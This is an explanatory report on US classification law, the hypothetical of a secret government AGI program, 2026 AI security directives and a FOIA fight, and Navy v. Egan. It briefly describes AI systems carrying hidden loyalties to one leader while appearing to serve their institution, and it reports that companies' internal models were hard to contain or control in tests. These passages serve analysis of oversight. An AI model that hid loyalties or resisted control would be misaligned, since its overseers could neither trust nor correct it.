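# Presidential Classification Authority and Control of Information About a Secret AGI Program

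## How does government secrecy work, and what could it hide about an AGI program?

Classification is the official marking of information to limit who may see it, because its unauthorized disclosure could damage national security. In the United States, the President runs this system, mostly through executive orders, which are written directives to the agencies under him. Presidents also claim that the Constitution itself gives them this power, citing *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, a 1988 Supreme Court decision about a security clearance. On the strongest reading of that claim, Congress cannot make a President share a secret he wants to keep.

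Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Some researchers expect the US government to take charge of building it, and a congressional commission has asked Congress to fund the attempt. In this report, a secret AGI program means a classified effort that the executive branch runs or directs. The government has made some other AI work secret, but no such AGI program is publicly known, so the case is hypothetical. It is a hard case for the President's claim to control classified information, because the facts officials would have most reason to protect are largely those an outsider would need to tell whether the program was safe or lawful.

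### How information becomes secret

The main classification rules are in Barack Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which no later President appears to have replaced as of December 2026. The Information Security Oversight Office at the National Archives oversees the order. The office still had a director in May 2026, when the Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) listed him as the board's executive secretary. But a President can revoke the order at will, as Obama's order revoked Bill Clinton's 1995 order and George W. Bush's changes to it.

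Classified information has three levels, based on the harm an official expects from a leak. Leaking Confidential information could cause "damage" to national security, leaking Secret information "serious damage", and leaking Top Secret information "exceptionally grave damage". The official must be able to identify or describe the damage. Only some officials may make the initial decision to classify information: the President, the Vice President, agency heads and others whom the President designates, and people to whom they delegate the power in writing.

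Most people who mark documents are not on that list. Anyone who copies, summarizes or restates classified information must carry its marking forward, and doesn't need classifying authority to do so. So if a senior official decided that a model's test results were Top Secret, that one decision would apply to every memo and slide that repeated them.

The information must also fall into one of eight subject categories, which include weapons systems, intelligence activities, scientific or technological matters relating to national security, and the capabilities or vulnerabilities of systems. Any important fact about a national security AGI system would probably fit at least one. A more restrictive condition is that the government must own the information, control it, or have had it produced by or for itself. A private company's research does not become classified merely because it is dangerous,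 but it can once the company does the work for the government. Officials may also classify a compilation of unclassified items if the combination reveals something new. For example, a chip order, a power contract and a few job moves might each be public while an official list connecting them is classified.

Obama's order also limits classification. Officials may not classify information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or error, or to prevent embarrassment. They also may not classify basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security. If they cannot set an earlier date for declassification, the default is ten years. They can extend this to 25 years, and some material can stay classified longer. Cleared employees who think a marking is wrong can challenge it and appeal to an interagency panel.

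These limits are weaker than they look. The order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, and the President can change the panel's decisions. The ban on hiding illegality depends on the official's motive, so an official with a real security reason can classify a record that also shows a crime. Ten years is also a long time to keep a record secret when AI changes so quickly.

### Who gets to see it

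A security clearance is an official finding that a person may be trusted with classified information up to a given level. To see a particular secret, the person must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a "need to know". Obama's order defines that need as a determination "within the executive branch" that the person requires the information for a lawful and authorized governmental function. The executive branch therefore decides who needs its secrets, and this causes much of the conflict between Presidents and Congress over classified information.

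Intelligence agencies further limit access among people who already hold clearances by dividing their most sensitive material into compartments, each with its own access list. Someone with a Top Secret clearance may know nothing about a compartment that people in the same building work on. Congress made the Director of National Intelligence responsible for setting uniform procedures for this "sensitive compartmented information", as the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Authority to Permit Access to National Security Information* (2017) notes.

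The other device is the special access program, a classified program that limits access more tightly than its classification level alone would. Unless the President authorizes someone else, only the Attorney General, the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretaries of State, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, or their principal deputies may create one. They must find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the ordinary rules will not protect it, and they must keep the number of people with access reasonably small. For an extraordinarily sensitive program, the agency head may limit the Information Security Oversight Office's access to the office's director.

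A statute requires the Defense Department to report to Congress on its special access programs, and Obama's order leaves that statute intact. But the statute lets the Secretary of Defense waive normal reporting for a program, which then becomes a waived special access program. According to *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), the department shares information about a waived program only with the chair, the ranking member, the staff director and a designated security manager of each defense and intelligence committee. Patell and Guest think new weapons derived from powerful AI might well end up in special access programs, and suggest that the department bar waived status for these weapons. They want to reassure foreign rivals, but the change would also give more members of Congress access to the information.

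### The Constitution, statutes and orders

Rules about secrecy come from three places, and different people can change each. The President alone controls executive orders. He can amend one at any time, and he can depart from its usual procedures. The Congressional Research Service describes a long-observed informal practice of "instant declassification", in which officials release a secret because publicity serves an immediate need. In July 2026 President Trump said that Bill Pulte, one of his appointees, could declassify "whatever" he wants (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants*). An administration could therefore announce an AGI program's successes and keep the rest secret.

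Some secrecy rules are set by statute, which only Congress can pass. The clearest example is the Atomic Energy Act, which makes certain nuclear weapons information, called Restricted Data, secret. Obama's classification order leaves that information to the act. Other statutes punish disclosure, with up to ten years in prison for leaking communications intelligence. Congress can also regulate the release of secrets. Since the 2013 intelligence authorization act, an official who approves giving classified intelligence to the media must first tell the congressional intelligence committees. But Congress has generally deferred to the executive branch on what to classify, according to the Congressional Research Service.

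Congress could write a secrecy law for AI too. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) treats the Atomic Energy Act as a ready precedent and outlines a scheme that would let certain agencies classify sensitive AI research even when it was done outside the government. Such a law would remove the ownership condition, almost the only part of the current order that keeps a private laboratory's own work out of the classification system.

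Whether the President's control over classified information comes from the Constitution is disputed. No clause mentions classification, and Congress has national security powers of its own. Trump asserted in 2017 that his authority "flows from the Constitution and does not depend upon a legislative grant", based on his roles as commander in chief and head of the executive branch. Congress can change the terms of the President's control if it comes from orders and statutes. But if it comes from the Constitution and is exclusive, a law ordering him to disclose something may not bind him when he objects.

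### Where the idea of a government AGI program comes from

The best-known forecast of a government AGI project comes from *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. In the chapter on "The Project," Aschenbrenner predicts some form of government project by 2027 or 2028, with a few hundred researchers moving to a secure location. The arrangement might resemble the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin more than outright nationalization. The argument rests largely on security. A rival state that stole a finished model would gain everything at once, and Aschenbrenner doubts that a private company can stop a determined intelligence service. The forecast is not evidence that a project exists. In a footnote, Aschenbrenner notes that Congress did not know about the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built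 the atomic bomb, and adds, "We probably shouldn't repeat that here."

An official body, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, soon proposed something similar. Its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all twelve members approved, listed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI first among its key recommendations. The commission defined AGI more strictly than usual: it would have to at least match people in "all cognitive domains" and outdo even the most brilliant of them at any task. It asked Congress to give the executive branch broad multiyear contracting authority and to have the Secretary of Defense give the project's suppliers a top priority rating. Despite the program's name, the recommendation does not ask for secrecy. Congress would know the program existed, because it would create and fund it, but would not necessarily know much else.

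*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organization Forethought, gives the fullest account of the worry about who would control such a program. Even dictators have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out their wishes, and those people can refuse. The report argues that advanced AI could replace them. That would weaken a safeguard Aschenbrenner relies on, since he trusts the government with superintelligence partly because existing institutions restrain it, including generals who refuse illegal orders. The AI systems that replace people might be loyal to one leader, or they might have secret loyalties, serving one person while appearing to serve the institution. A few officials could also keep the most capable systems to themselves, and the report notes that they could demand exclusive access on security grounds.

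All of this depends on AI far more capable than what existed in early 2025, and the report makes no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power. It is relevant even to readers who don't expect a coup, because classification gives officials the same lawful reason to keep others out whether their intentions are good or bad.

### What an administration could withhold

The government could hide the most by keeping the program's existence secret, because overseers cannot question or evaluate a program they do not know about. But its existence would also be the hardest fact to hide if the program were large. Aschenbrenner imagines trillions of dollars of investment and expects that Congress would have to be involved for that reason. Secretly adapting a company's existing model would take much less money and leave fewer traces.

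Even if Congress knew about the program, officials could still withhold what the models can do. Without test results, overseers could not judge whether the safeguards were adequate for the danger, or whether officials who claimed urgency were exaggerating. Comparing the models with outside work might not be possible either. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) raises the possibility that a government project would monopolize the necessary computing power, which would amount to a ban on comparable work elsewhere. Patell and Guest also argue that a rival that feared an overwhelming American military advantage might be tempted to attack first. Legislators who did not know how close the program was to such an advantage could not weigh that risk to their constituents.

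Whether the program is legal depends on how the government uses the system as well as what it can do, since the same general system could plan supply routes or search Americans' messages. The uses also determine which laws apply and which committee should be asking about the program. An overseer who didn't know them could not tell lawful intelligence work from surveillance of political opponents, and Congress could not judge whether an autonomous cyber operation was about to draw the country into a conflict.

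Secrecy could also hide the instructions given to an AI system. Developers write documents, often called model specifications, that set out how a system should behave and whose orders it should follow. Davidson and colleagues imagine military robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, with no clear guidance on which comes first. Someone who could not read the instructions could not judge whether the system would refuse an unlawful order. Even reading them might not be enough, because a secret loyalty would not appear in the document. Finding one may take access to the training data and the model's internal workings, and Davidson and colleagues warn that auditors may not get that access, perhaps on national security grounds.

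An agency would least like to discuss its failures. Without records of accidents, disobeyed instructions and missed warnings, an overseer could not judge whether the program's tests predict anything or whether the program should continue. Obama's order forbids classifying such records to hide errors or prevent embarrassment, but it allows classifying information about a system's vulnerabilities, which an account of how the system failed would also reveal. An honest official would therefore often have good grounds to classify the same records that others might want to hide for improper reasons.

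### Hidden twice

All of these facts are classified, and some would stay hidden even if they were declassified. This is the central point of *The Double Black Box* (Deeks, 2025). The outer box is the ordinary secrecy of national security work, and the inner box is the AI system, whose route from input to output is hard even for its makers to follow. *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025), a review of the book, describes the consequences for Congress. Legislators may not know why an AI-powered weapon failed, how much autonomy it had, or whether intelligence officials used AI to produce an important report, so they may not know which incidents to investigate.

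The two boxes call for different remedies. A subpoena or a reporting law can require officials to hand over documents they have, but it cannot produce an explanation that nobody in the agency has. Patel adds that existing notice rules assume separate, identifiable actions, such as a covert operation, while an AI system that supports commanders may run continuously. Congress would have to decide which of the system's many outputs should be reported, and Patel doubts that members and their staffs have the expertise to evaluate what they receive.

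Deeks lists the traditional overseers as Congress, the courts, the executive branch's own lawyers, and inspectors general, who must investigate their own agencies and report to both the agency head and Congress. Whistleblowers, employees who report wrongdoing, can give any of these overseers facts the agency has not volunteered. Deeks also considers technology companies as a possible check, but Patel is skeptical because the companies have pushed hard for the government to adopt their products.

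Contractors now have a further reason to keep quiet. In November 2026 the White House issued an executive order titled *Protecting the Executive's Privileges and Enhancing Efficiencies in Federal Contracting* (2026). Contractors must report requests from Congress to the administration and withhold whatever it deems privileged, or risk losing their contracts, according to Wakeman (2026), in *Trump exec order pushes White House as gatekeeper between contractors and Congress*. The order rests on executive privilege, the President's claimed right to withhold certain information from Congress and the courts, so it could apply even to company information with no classification marking. If an AGI program ran through contractors, as Aschenbrenner expects, the administration would learn of a committee's questions to the company and could block any answers it deemed privileged.

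## What has the US government already made secret about advanced AI?

Most of the information about advanced AI that the US government is known to have classified, or refused to release, consists of tests, rules and plans for models that private companies build. Most of this secrecy dates from June 2026, when President Trump signed two directives three days apart. The first covers how the government examines the most capable private models, and the second covers how military and intelligence agencies obtain and use AI.

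### The classified test

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2, and the Federal Register published it three days later. Most of the order concerns cybersecurity. Section 3(a) requires several agencies to develop "a classified benchmarking process" that measures the cyber capabilities of AI models, such as their ability to find and exploit software weaknesses. The agencies must also set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's classified networks, makes the final decision. Agencies may share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate".

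The order never defines "covered frontier model", as the Congressional Research Service noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The definition instead depends on a classified threshold, so a company may not know whether its next model will be covered unless officials choose to tell it.

There are good security reasons to keep a test like this secret. A published version would show foreign intelligence services which attacks the NSA thinks current models can carry out. Developers could also train a model on the test questions, which would make its score meaningless, or keep its score just under a published threshold. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute criticized the secrecy around the rest of the process, but told The Daily Signal for *SCOOP* (2026) that there "may be good reasons to classify the benchmark".

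Because of this secrecy, outsiders cannot tell whether the test is any good. The test also covers only cyber capabilities, so even for an AGI system it would measure only hacking ability. The executive branch already classifies some facts about what AI models can do, even when a private company built the model, and this is the important precedent for a secret AGI program. The company's own research may fall outside the classification system, but the NSA's measurements of the model are government information.

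### Secret without being classified

Section 3(b) of the order directs the same agencies to design a voluntary framework for developers. Developers can use it to ask whether a model still under development is covered, give the government access to a covered model, and help choose the "trusted partners" that will get it early. The government can have access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to those partners. Section 3(b) does not classify the framework. Under Section 3(c), nothing in Section 3 authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

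On August 3 the White House announced that it had finished the framework on time, but would not disclose its contents. An unnamed White House official explained the decision in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*: "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean" the administration was "going to broadcast them to everyone." The official claimed a right to withhold the document but gave no security reason. The Daily Signal reported two other defenses of the secrecy: national security and ongoing changes to the document.

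The next day, White House staff went over the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Three people familiar with the discussions said that only participating companies would get the details (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*). The executive order did not require the White House to publish anything.

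Some of the contents leaked anyway. Axios' *Scoop*, citing people briefed on the meetings, reports that the framework covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. It excludes open models, which anyone can download. During the government's review, a model would be kept in a high-security environment with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part in the review.

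Much of this is procedure, and publishing it seems unlikely to help an adversary. Chilson saw "no good reason to hide how the program works." Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, also objected to the secrecy. In August a group of senators asked the administration to explain, within 30 days, its policy on access to AI models in an unclassified reply, with a classified annex if necessary. Their *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), released by Senator Gillibrand's office, also called for a public framework based on a statute. In September Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) warned that public trust would suffer. Its signers included organizations as far apart politically as Americans for Prosperity and the Center for American Progress.

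Confidentiality may also make companies more willing to cooperate. The executive order promises to protect their intellectual property, and a company may hesitate to hand over an unreleased model if its competitors can read the terms. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, whose White House office coordinates cyber policy, has warned against overregulation and urged closer work with industry (Starks, 2026, *National cyber director*). Encouraging cooperation justifies protecting a company's secrets, but it is a less convincing reason to hide the rules that apply to every company.

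It is also unclear how voluntary the arrangement is, because companies may not feel free to refuse a review after what happened to the AI company Anthropic. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which opened a lawsuit over the framework, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a directive under its export-control powers on June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order. Within ninety minutes, Anthropic had suspended worldwide access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The department lifted the controls on June 30. The complaint adds that the government had never before used this authority to control access to an AI model. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how the episode might affect companies' willingness to comply.

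### The lawsuit over the framework

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, subject to a list of exemptions. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that works against authoritarian government in the United States, used the act on August 7 to request the framework from four agencies. It sued them on September 1. The defendants are Cairncross's office, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury Department and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau.

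Protect Democracy said it was not seeking classified information. Its request left out the benchmarks and the threshold, and asked for the framework's text, the terms of participation, the names of the participants and the legal authority behind the program. It also argued that neither the public nor Congress had seen the program's rules, although Congress was about to vote on a related law. In July the White House had launched GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which companies and agencies share information about software flaws. The related law gave companies legal protection for sharing that information, and the protection was due to expire on September 30. The administration wanted Congress to renew it, and a senior official had said that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" if it lapsed.

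The first release came in mid-September. The science and technology office produced 132 pages and redacted nearly all of them, as Marcus (2026) showed in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. That month the two sides reached an agreement, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories of records. On October 30 Cairncross's office answered for all four agencies. It had found 30 records totaling 60 pages, and it withheld every page. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarized the government's list of the records and its grounds for withholding them:

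| Records | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31 | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; legal privileges |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated May 24 | 7 | Legal privileges |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

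The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite the September agreement. An agency can still claim exemptions for the records that remain after a request is narrowed.

The national security claim is hard to reconcile with what the White House had said in August. That exemption applies only to properly classified records, but the administration had first withheld the framework by choice, and the official who spoke to Axios had treated it as unclassified. The official may have been wrong, or the agencies may have classified the framework later. Obama's classification order allows agencies to classify a document even after someone has requested it, under extra conditions. The October letter warned of "grave damage to national security", which does not quite match the wording of any of the three classification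 levels.

The draft order may matter more than the framework because the government identified it as the record that covers the legal authority for both the framework and GOLD EAGLE. According to the government's list, the draft includes discussion between Cairncross's office and the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), the Justice Department office whose opinions the executive branch customarily treats as binding. The public therefore cannot read the rules or the legal reasoning behind them. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed a separate request, told The Daily Signal that the agencies involved do not have executive privilege. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of the government's grounds by early November.

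None of these records is known to describe a government-built model. The case is still useful evidence about how an administration might treat a secret AGI program, because the stakes were much lower. The framework is seven pages long, and officials had already shown it to several companies.

### NSPM-11 and its classified annex

Trump signed the second directive, a national security presidential memorandum, on June 5. A President need not publish such a memorandum in the Federal Register, but the White House has published the main text as *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum applies to the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War), the intelligence agencies, and other agencies with national security roles. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents it as a way to get the best AI systems to soldiers and intelligence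 officers while "ensuring their responsible use".

The memorandum has one sentence about a classified annex, which was to cover "sensitive national security issues" and was due within 90 days, by September 3. The White House does not appear to have confirmed publicly that it issued the annex. The annex could cover something as routine as intelligence on foreign AI or as important as a government effort to build its own models, so it is weak evidence for a secret AGI program. But if such a program existed, the annex is one place where a President could set out instructions for it.

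The memorandum's public text already permits much of what a program would need. Agencies should normally adapt commercial or open-source AI. If security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable, they may customize a model themselves or "develop AI technologies internally". The memorandum sets no limit on how capable an internally developed system may be. It also orders a plan for giving agencies enough computing power. The plan should include high-security facilities for advanced AI computing "to support next-generation AI systems operating at scale". Congress would have to fund these facilities, so lawmakers would at least know they exist.

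The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that government personnel depend on for their missions. A company also may not make material changes to the system without the government's knowledge and approval. The rule has an obvious military purpose, which is to keep a supplier from switching off a system during a battle. It would also stop a company from cutting off a system that it believed officials were using illegally. Agencies must generally end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although they can grant waivers of up to a year.

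The Defense Department had already clashed with Anthropic over limits on its use of the company's models. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes the government's response as retaliation. However, Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reports that a divided federal appeals court found the department justified in excluding the models from its supply chain.

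The memorandum does contain limits on the government. It forbids agencies to develop or use American AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance, and it requires them to test the systems they adopt. Commanders and agency heads are responsible for compliance. But the reports it specifies go to officials around the President:

- Agency heads must report contract waivers to the President's science and national security advisers.
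- A joint strategy for managing AI risks goes to those two advisers, the budget director and the National Cyber Director.
- Standard methods for testing AI go to the science adviser and the National Cyber Director, at whatever classification level is appropriate.

Neither NSPM-11 nor Executive Order 14409 names Congress as a recipient of any report. Reporting duties that Congress has already imposed by statute still apply, and each directive must operate "consistent with applicable law". But if no statute covers a particular fact about these programs, neither published text would require anyone to tell Congress about it.

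### Testing moves closer to the White House

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department unit, tested companies' models before release and, until June 2026, published information about what they could do. The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials told the center in June to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarized the Journal's account.

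By November the unit was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press story carried as PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The story described the center as an independent division of the Commerce Department, and its headline noted concerns about that independence. Informal reporting can leave fewer records for an investigator to find. Moving the work closer to the White House could also strengthen claims of privilege, and in the Protect Democracy case the government already relies partly on the presidential communications privilege.

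The intelligence agencies are also getting a larger role. Trump issued an order on "super intelligence" on September 29. In early October, according to the Washington Examiner, he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Clayton is one of the few officials who can create a special access program, but the task force was announced publicly, and its existence does not show that the government is building a model.

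### From private models to a secret program

An August commentary in Semafor argued against reading too much into the secrecy around the framework, because "there isn't a ball to hide yet". It reasoned that private companies know far more about AI safety than the government does, and that the framework's main use is to give officials an early look at what is coming. That could help with cyber offense and defense, which a government would want to keep private anyway. The commentary acknowledged that secrecy does not inspire confidence, and that nobody approves drugs or tests cars by secret methods.

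The leaks give this view some support, since a seven-page document that does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" is unlikely to contain the government's deepest knowledge of AI. But if companies have most of the knowledge, a secret program would probably begin there. In November 2026 Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed their strongest models were safe to release. An administration that wanted a secret AGI program might therefore not have to start from nothing, because it could ask a company for a model the public had never seen.

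The framework would probably not bring such a model to the government's attention. People who spoke to Axios said officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. The access period is tied to a planned release, so a model that a company keeps for its own use might never enter the process. An agency could still make a separate agreement with the company, and NSPM-11 already allows agencies to customize commercial models. No public evidence shows that any agency has done this with an unreleased model.

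Outsiders cannot tell what the government may do even with models that go through the framework. The executive order makes access subject to "use" requirements but leaves the details to the framework, which the administration is withholding. The rules might allow only testing, or they might also let an agency use the model in its own operations. A critic quoted in AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* was concerned that the government might use harmful capabilities that companies were building or testing.

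Suppose a company adapted a copy of an unreleased model for an intelligence agency and ran it in one of the new high-security facilities. The resulting test scores, instructions and failure reports would meet the ownership condition in Obama's order, so officials could classify them from the start.

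## What did Navy v. Egan decide, and what did it leave open?

After officials classified an AGI program's records, someone would still have to decide who could read them. Presidents base their claim to that power on *Egan*, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) calls "a cornerstone of national security law". The case was about a laborer who lost his job at a submarine base.

### The laborer and the Board

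Thomas Egan started work in November 1981 at a Navy facility in Bremerton, Washington, that repaired and restocked Trident submarines, which carry nuclear weapons. The Navy treated every job there as sensitive, so he could stay only if he passed a security check. In February 1983 it told him it intended to deny him a clearance. As Justice Harry Blackmun recounted in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Navy cited convictions for assault and for possessing a gun as a felon, two older gun convictions that Egan had left off his application, and his own statements about past drinking problems. Egan replied that he had paid his debt to society, that he had not understood the form to ask about convictions more than seven years old, and that alcohol had not been a problem for three years. The Navy denied the clearance and fired him that July.

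Federal law gave the Navy two ways to remove Egan. Under a special national security provision, he would have had a hearing inside the agency but no appeal outside it. The Navy could also remove him for "cause", like any other employee, in which case he could appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an executive branch body that hears federal workers' appeals. The Navy chose the second way. Everyone agreed that Egan could appeal, but they disagreed about what the Board could examine. The Navy thought the Board could check only whether the job required a clearance, whether the Navy had denied one, and whether it had followed the required procedures. Egan wanted the Board to decide whether the denial was justified.

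A Board official ruled for Egan, the full Board reversed her, and a federal appeals court reversed the Board. In February 1988 the Supreme Court ruled for the Navy, 5 to 3, with Justice Anthony Kennedy not taking part. It held that the Board had no authority to review the substance of a clearance denial.

Blackmun's first argument was about national security. A clearance is a prediction about whether someone might give away secrets, perhaps under pressure, and Blackmun thought an outside body without the right expertise could not reasonably decide how much risk was acceptable. His second argument was about the civil service law of 1978, which did not provide for the Board to review clearances. The Board's standard of proof was also a poor fit. An agency should grant a clearance only when doing so is "clearly consistent" with national security, so doubts count against the employee. But the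 Board requires the agency to show that its case is more likely right than wrong, so Board review would have shifted the burden to the Navy.

Justice Byron White dissented, joined by Justices William Brennan and Thurgood Marshall. White accepted that the government has a compelling interest in protecting secrets, but he read the statutes differently from the majority. Congress had written a special procedure for security firings that guaranteed a hearing, and an agency that did not trust the Board could use that procedure instead. The Navy chose the other procedure and so avoided any hearing on whether Egan was a security risk. White worried that an employee could now lose a job over false allegations. He also noted that Egan's case did not seem to involve sensitive information.

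The majority and the dissent argued about whether Congress had given the Board this power. Neither suggested that Congress could not have done so.

### Two passages

Presidents rely on a passage early in the opinion's discussion of national security. After noting that the President is commander in chief, Blackmun wrote that the President's authority to classify information, control access to it and decide who can be trusted with it comes "primarily" from the Constitution and "exists quite apart from any explicit congressional grant". Three pages later, he wrote that courts have traditionally been reluctant to intrude on the executive branch in military and national security affairs "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise".

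The first passage identifies the source of the President's power but does not address what happens when Congress limits it by law. A President can have the power to act when Congress has not legislated and still have to oby a statute once Congress passes one. The second passage implies that Congress can sometimes provide otherwise, but it concerns when courts should hold back and does not decide what Congress may demand for itself.

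Only a court's holding binds lower courts, not its dicta, which are remarks it did not need to decide the case. To decide *Egan*, the Court had to conclude only that Congress had not authorized the Board to review clearance denials. Some of the constitutional discussion supported that conclusion. The appeals court had presumed that Congress allows review unless a statute rules it out, and Blackmun used the President's constitutional role to explain why that presumption does not hold for clearances.

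The Court found no statute contrary to the President's authority, so it did not decide whether the President would win against one or test the exception for cases in which Congress has "provided otherwise". Nobody in the case had asked to see a classified document, so the Court's remark about the President's authority to classify and control information went well beyond the dispute.

### How later courts read the case

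Louis Fisher, a constitutional specialist at the Law Library of Congress, examined how courts had used *Navy v. Egan* in more than 180 decisions. His *Judicial Interpretations of Egan* (2009) concludes that the case was about the meaning of a statute and that the opinion's constitutional passages misled many later courts.

Much of Fisher's evidence comes from the case's own record. In its brief, the Justice Department described the issue as "one of statutory construction" and said that courts traditionally stay out of military and security affairs "absent an unambiguous grant of jurisdiction by Congress", which is close to the exception Blackmun later wrote. The brief said that the President's authority flows "directly" from the Constitution, and Blackmun changed this to "primarily". A one-page summary in Blackmun's papers describes the holding purely as a reading of the statute. At oral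 argument, Egan's lawyer, William Nold, complained that the government was "building a cloud around the statute" and calling it national security.

Courts disagreed about how broadly to read *Egan*. A month after the decision, one federal appeals court treated it as a narrow ruling about the Board's powers. In 1990 another relied on *Egan*'s "logic" to hold that a district court could not review the merits of a clearance decision about a defense contractor's employee, although the Board had no part in that case. Fisher also found decisions, including appeals court rulings from 2002 and 2003, that repeated the language about deference but left out the exception for Congress. In 2002 a district judge rejected the government's broad reading. The judge observed that the Constitution's text does not expressly give the executive branch control over national security information, and that *Egan*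 does not address what happens when the President's discretion conflicts with another part of the Constitution.

Fisher worked for Congress and argues for its powers throughout the study. Fisher calls the constitutional passages digressions, which understates how much they helped Blackmun reject the presumption in favor of review. But Fisher is right that the dispute was between two parts of the executive branch. The Justice Department was there to defend presidential power, and Egan's lawyer had little reason to defend the powers of Congress.

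### The best case for a broader reading

On the exclusive-control view, the Constitution gives the President final control of national security information, and Congress cannot override it. Supporters of this view can find much in *Egan* to rely on. The passage about the President's authority covers classification and access to information as well as clearances. The order of the opinion also helps them, because Blackmun reached his conclusion from earlier national security cases before turning to the civil service law, which left the Court "fortified" in that conclusion. Supporters can therefore read the statutory argument as secondary.

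They also argue, on practical grounds, that the official responsible for a secret has to deal with the consequences of a leak, and every additional reader makes a leak more likely. Blackmun quoted an earlier case as saying that this official should have "the final say" on whom to trust. If a specialized board and the courts are badly placed to overrule that judgment, a congressional committee may be no better placed. And if the power comes from the Constitution, an ordinary statute cannot take all of it away. For example, it is at least doubtful that Congress could order the President to give a particular engineer a clearance.

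None of this shows that Congress lacks power of its own. On the competing shared-power view, Congress may also regulate national security information and require the President to share it. That view is consistent with everything the Court said in 1988. The exclusive-control view is harder to reconcile with the Court's exception for Congress, because a majority that thought Congress had no say would have had little reason to include it. The Justice Department has nonetheless cited *Egan* in letters telling congressional leaders that the President controls access to national security information, and its Office of Legal Counsel has also used the case against Congress.

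### Claims that the government broke the Constitution

Thomas Egan did not claim in the Supreme Court that the Navy had violated his constitutional rights. Such a claim reached the Court less than four months later, in *Webster v. Doe* (1988). The CIA had fired an employee because he was gay, under a statute that let the agency's director fire anyone when the director thought it necessary or advisable in the interests of the United States. The Court held that judges could not review whether a firing met that standard, because Congress had left the question to the director. But judges could hear the employee's claim that the firing violated the Constitution, because Congress had not clearly ruled such claims out.

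Fisher notes that the majority did not mention *Egan*. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor cited it in a partial dissent to support the view that the director's control over access to secrets comes primarily from the President's constitutional power. She added that Congress could keep the lower courts from infringing on that power. Fisher replies that if Congress can reinforce the President's authority by statute, it can also limit that authority by statute.

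*Webster* was about a firing, so lower courts had to work out what it meant for clearances. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, separates the reasons for a clearance decision from the methods used to reach it. Judge Amir Ali of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia traced this line of cases in *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2025). In 1993 the D.C. Circuit let employees argue that questions the government asked in security investigations violated their privacy and their right not to incriminate themselves. In 2012 it allowed a discrimination claim alleging that a government employee had prompted a clearance investigation with information he knew was false. But in *Lee v. Garland* (2024) it held that courts cannot hear even a constitutional claim that attacks the substance of a decision to revoke a clearance.

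*Lee* is the government's best recent precedent, but it has an exception much like the one in *Egan*. The D.C. Circuit said that judges have no workable standards for reviewing these decisions, "at least absent congressional action to restrict executive discretion in this area."

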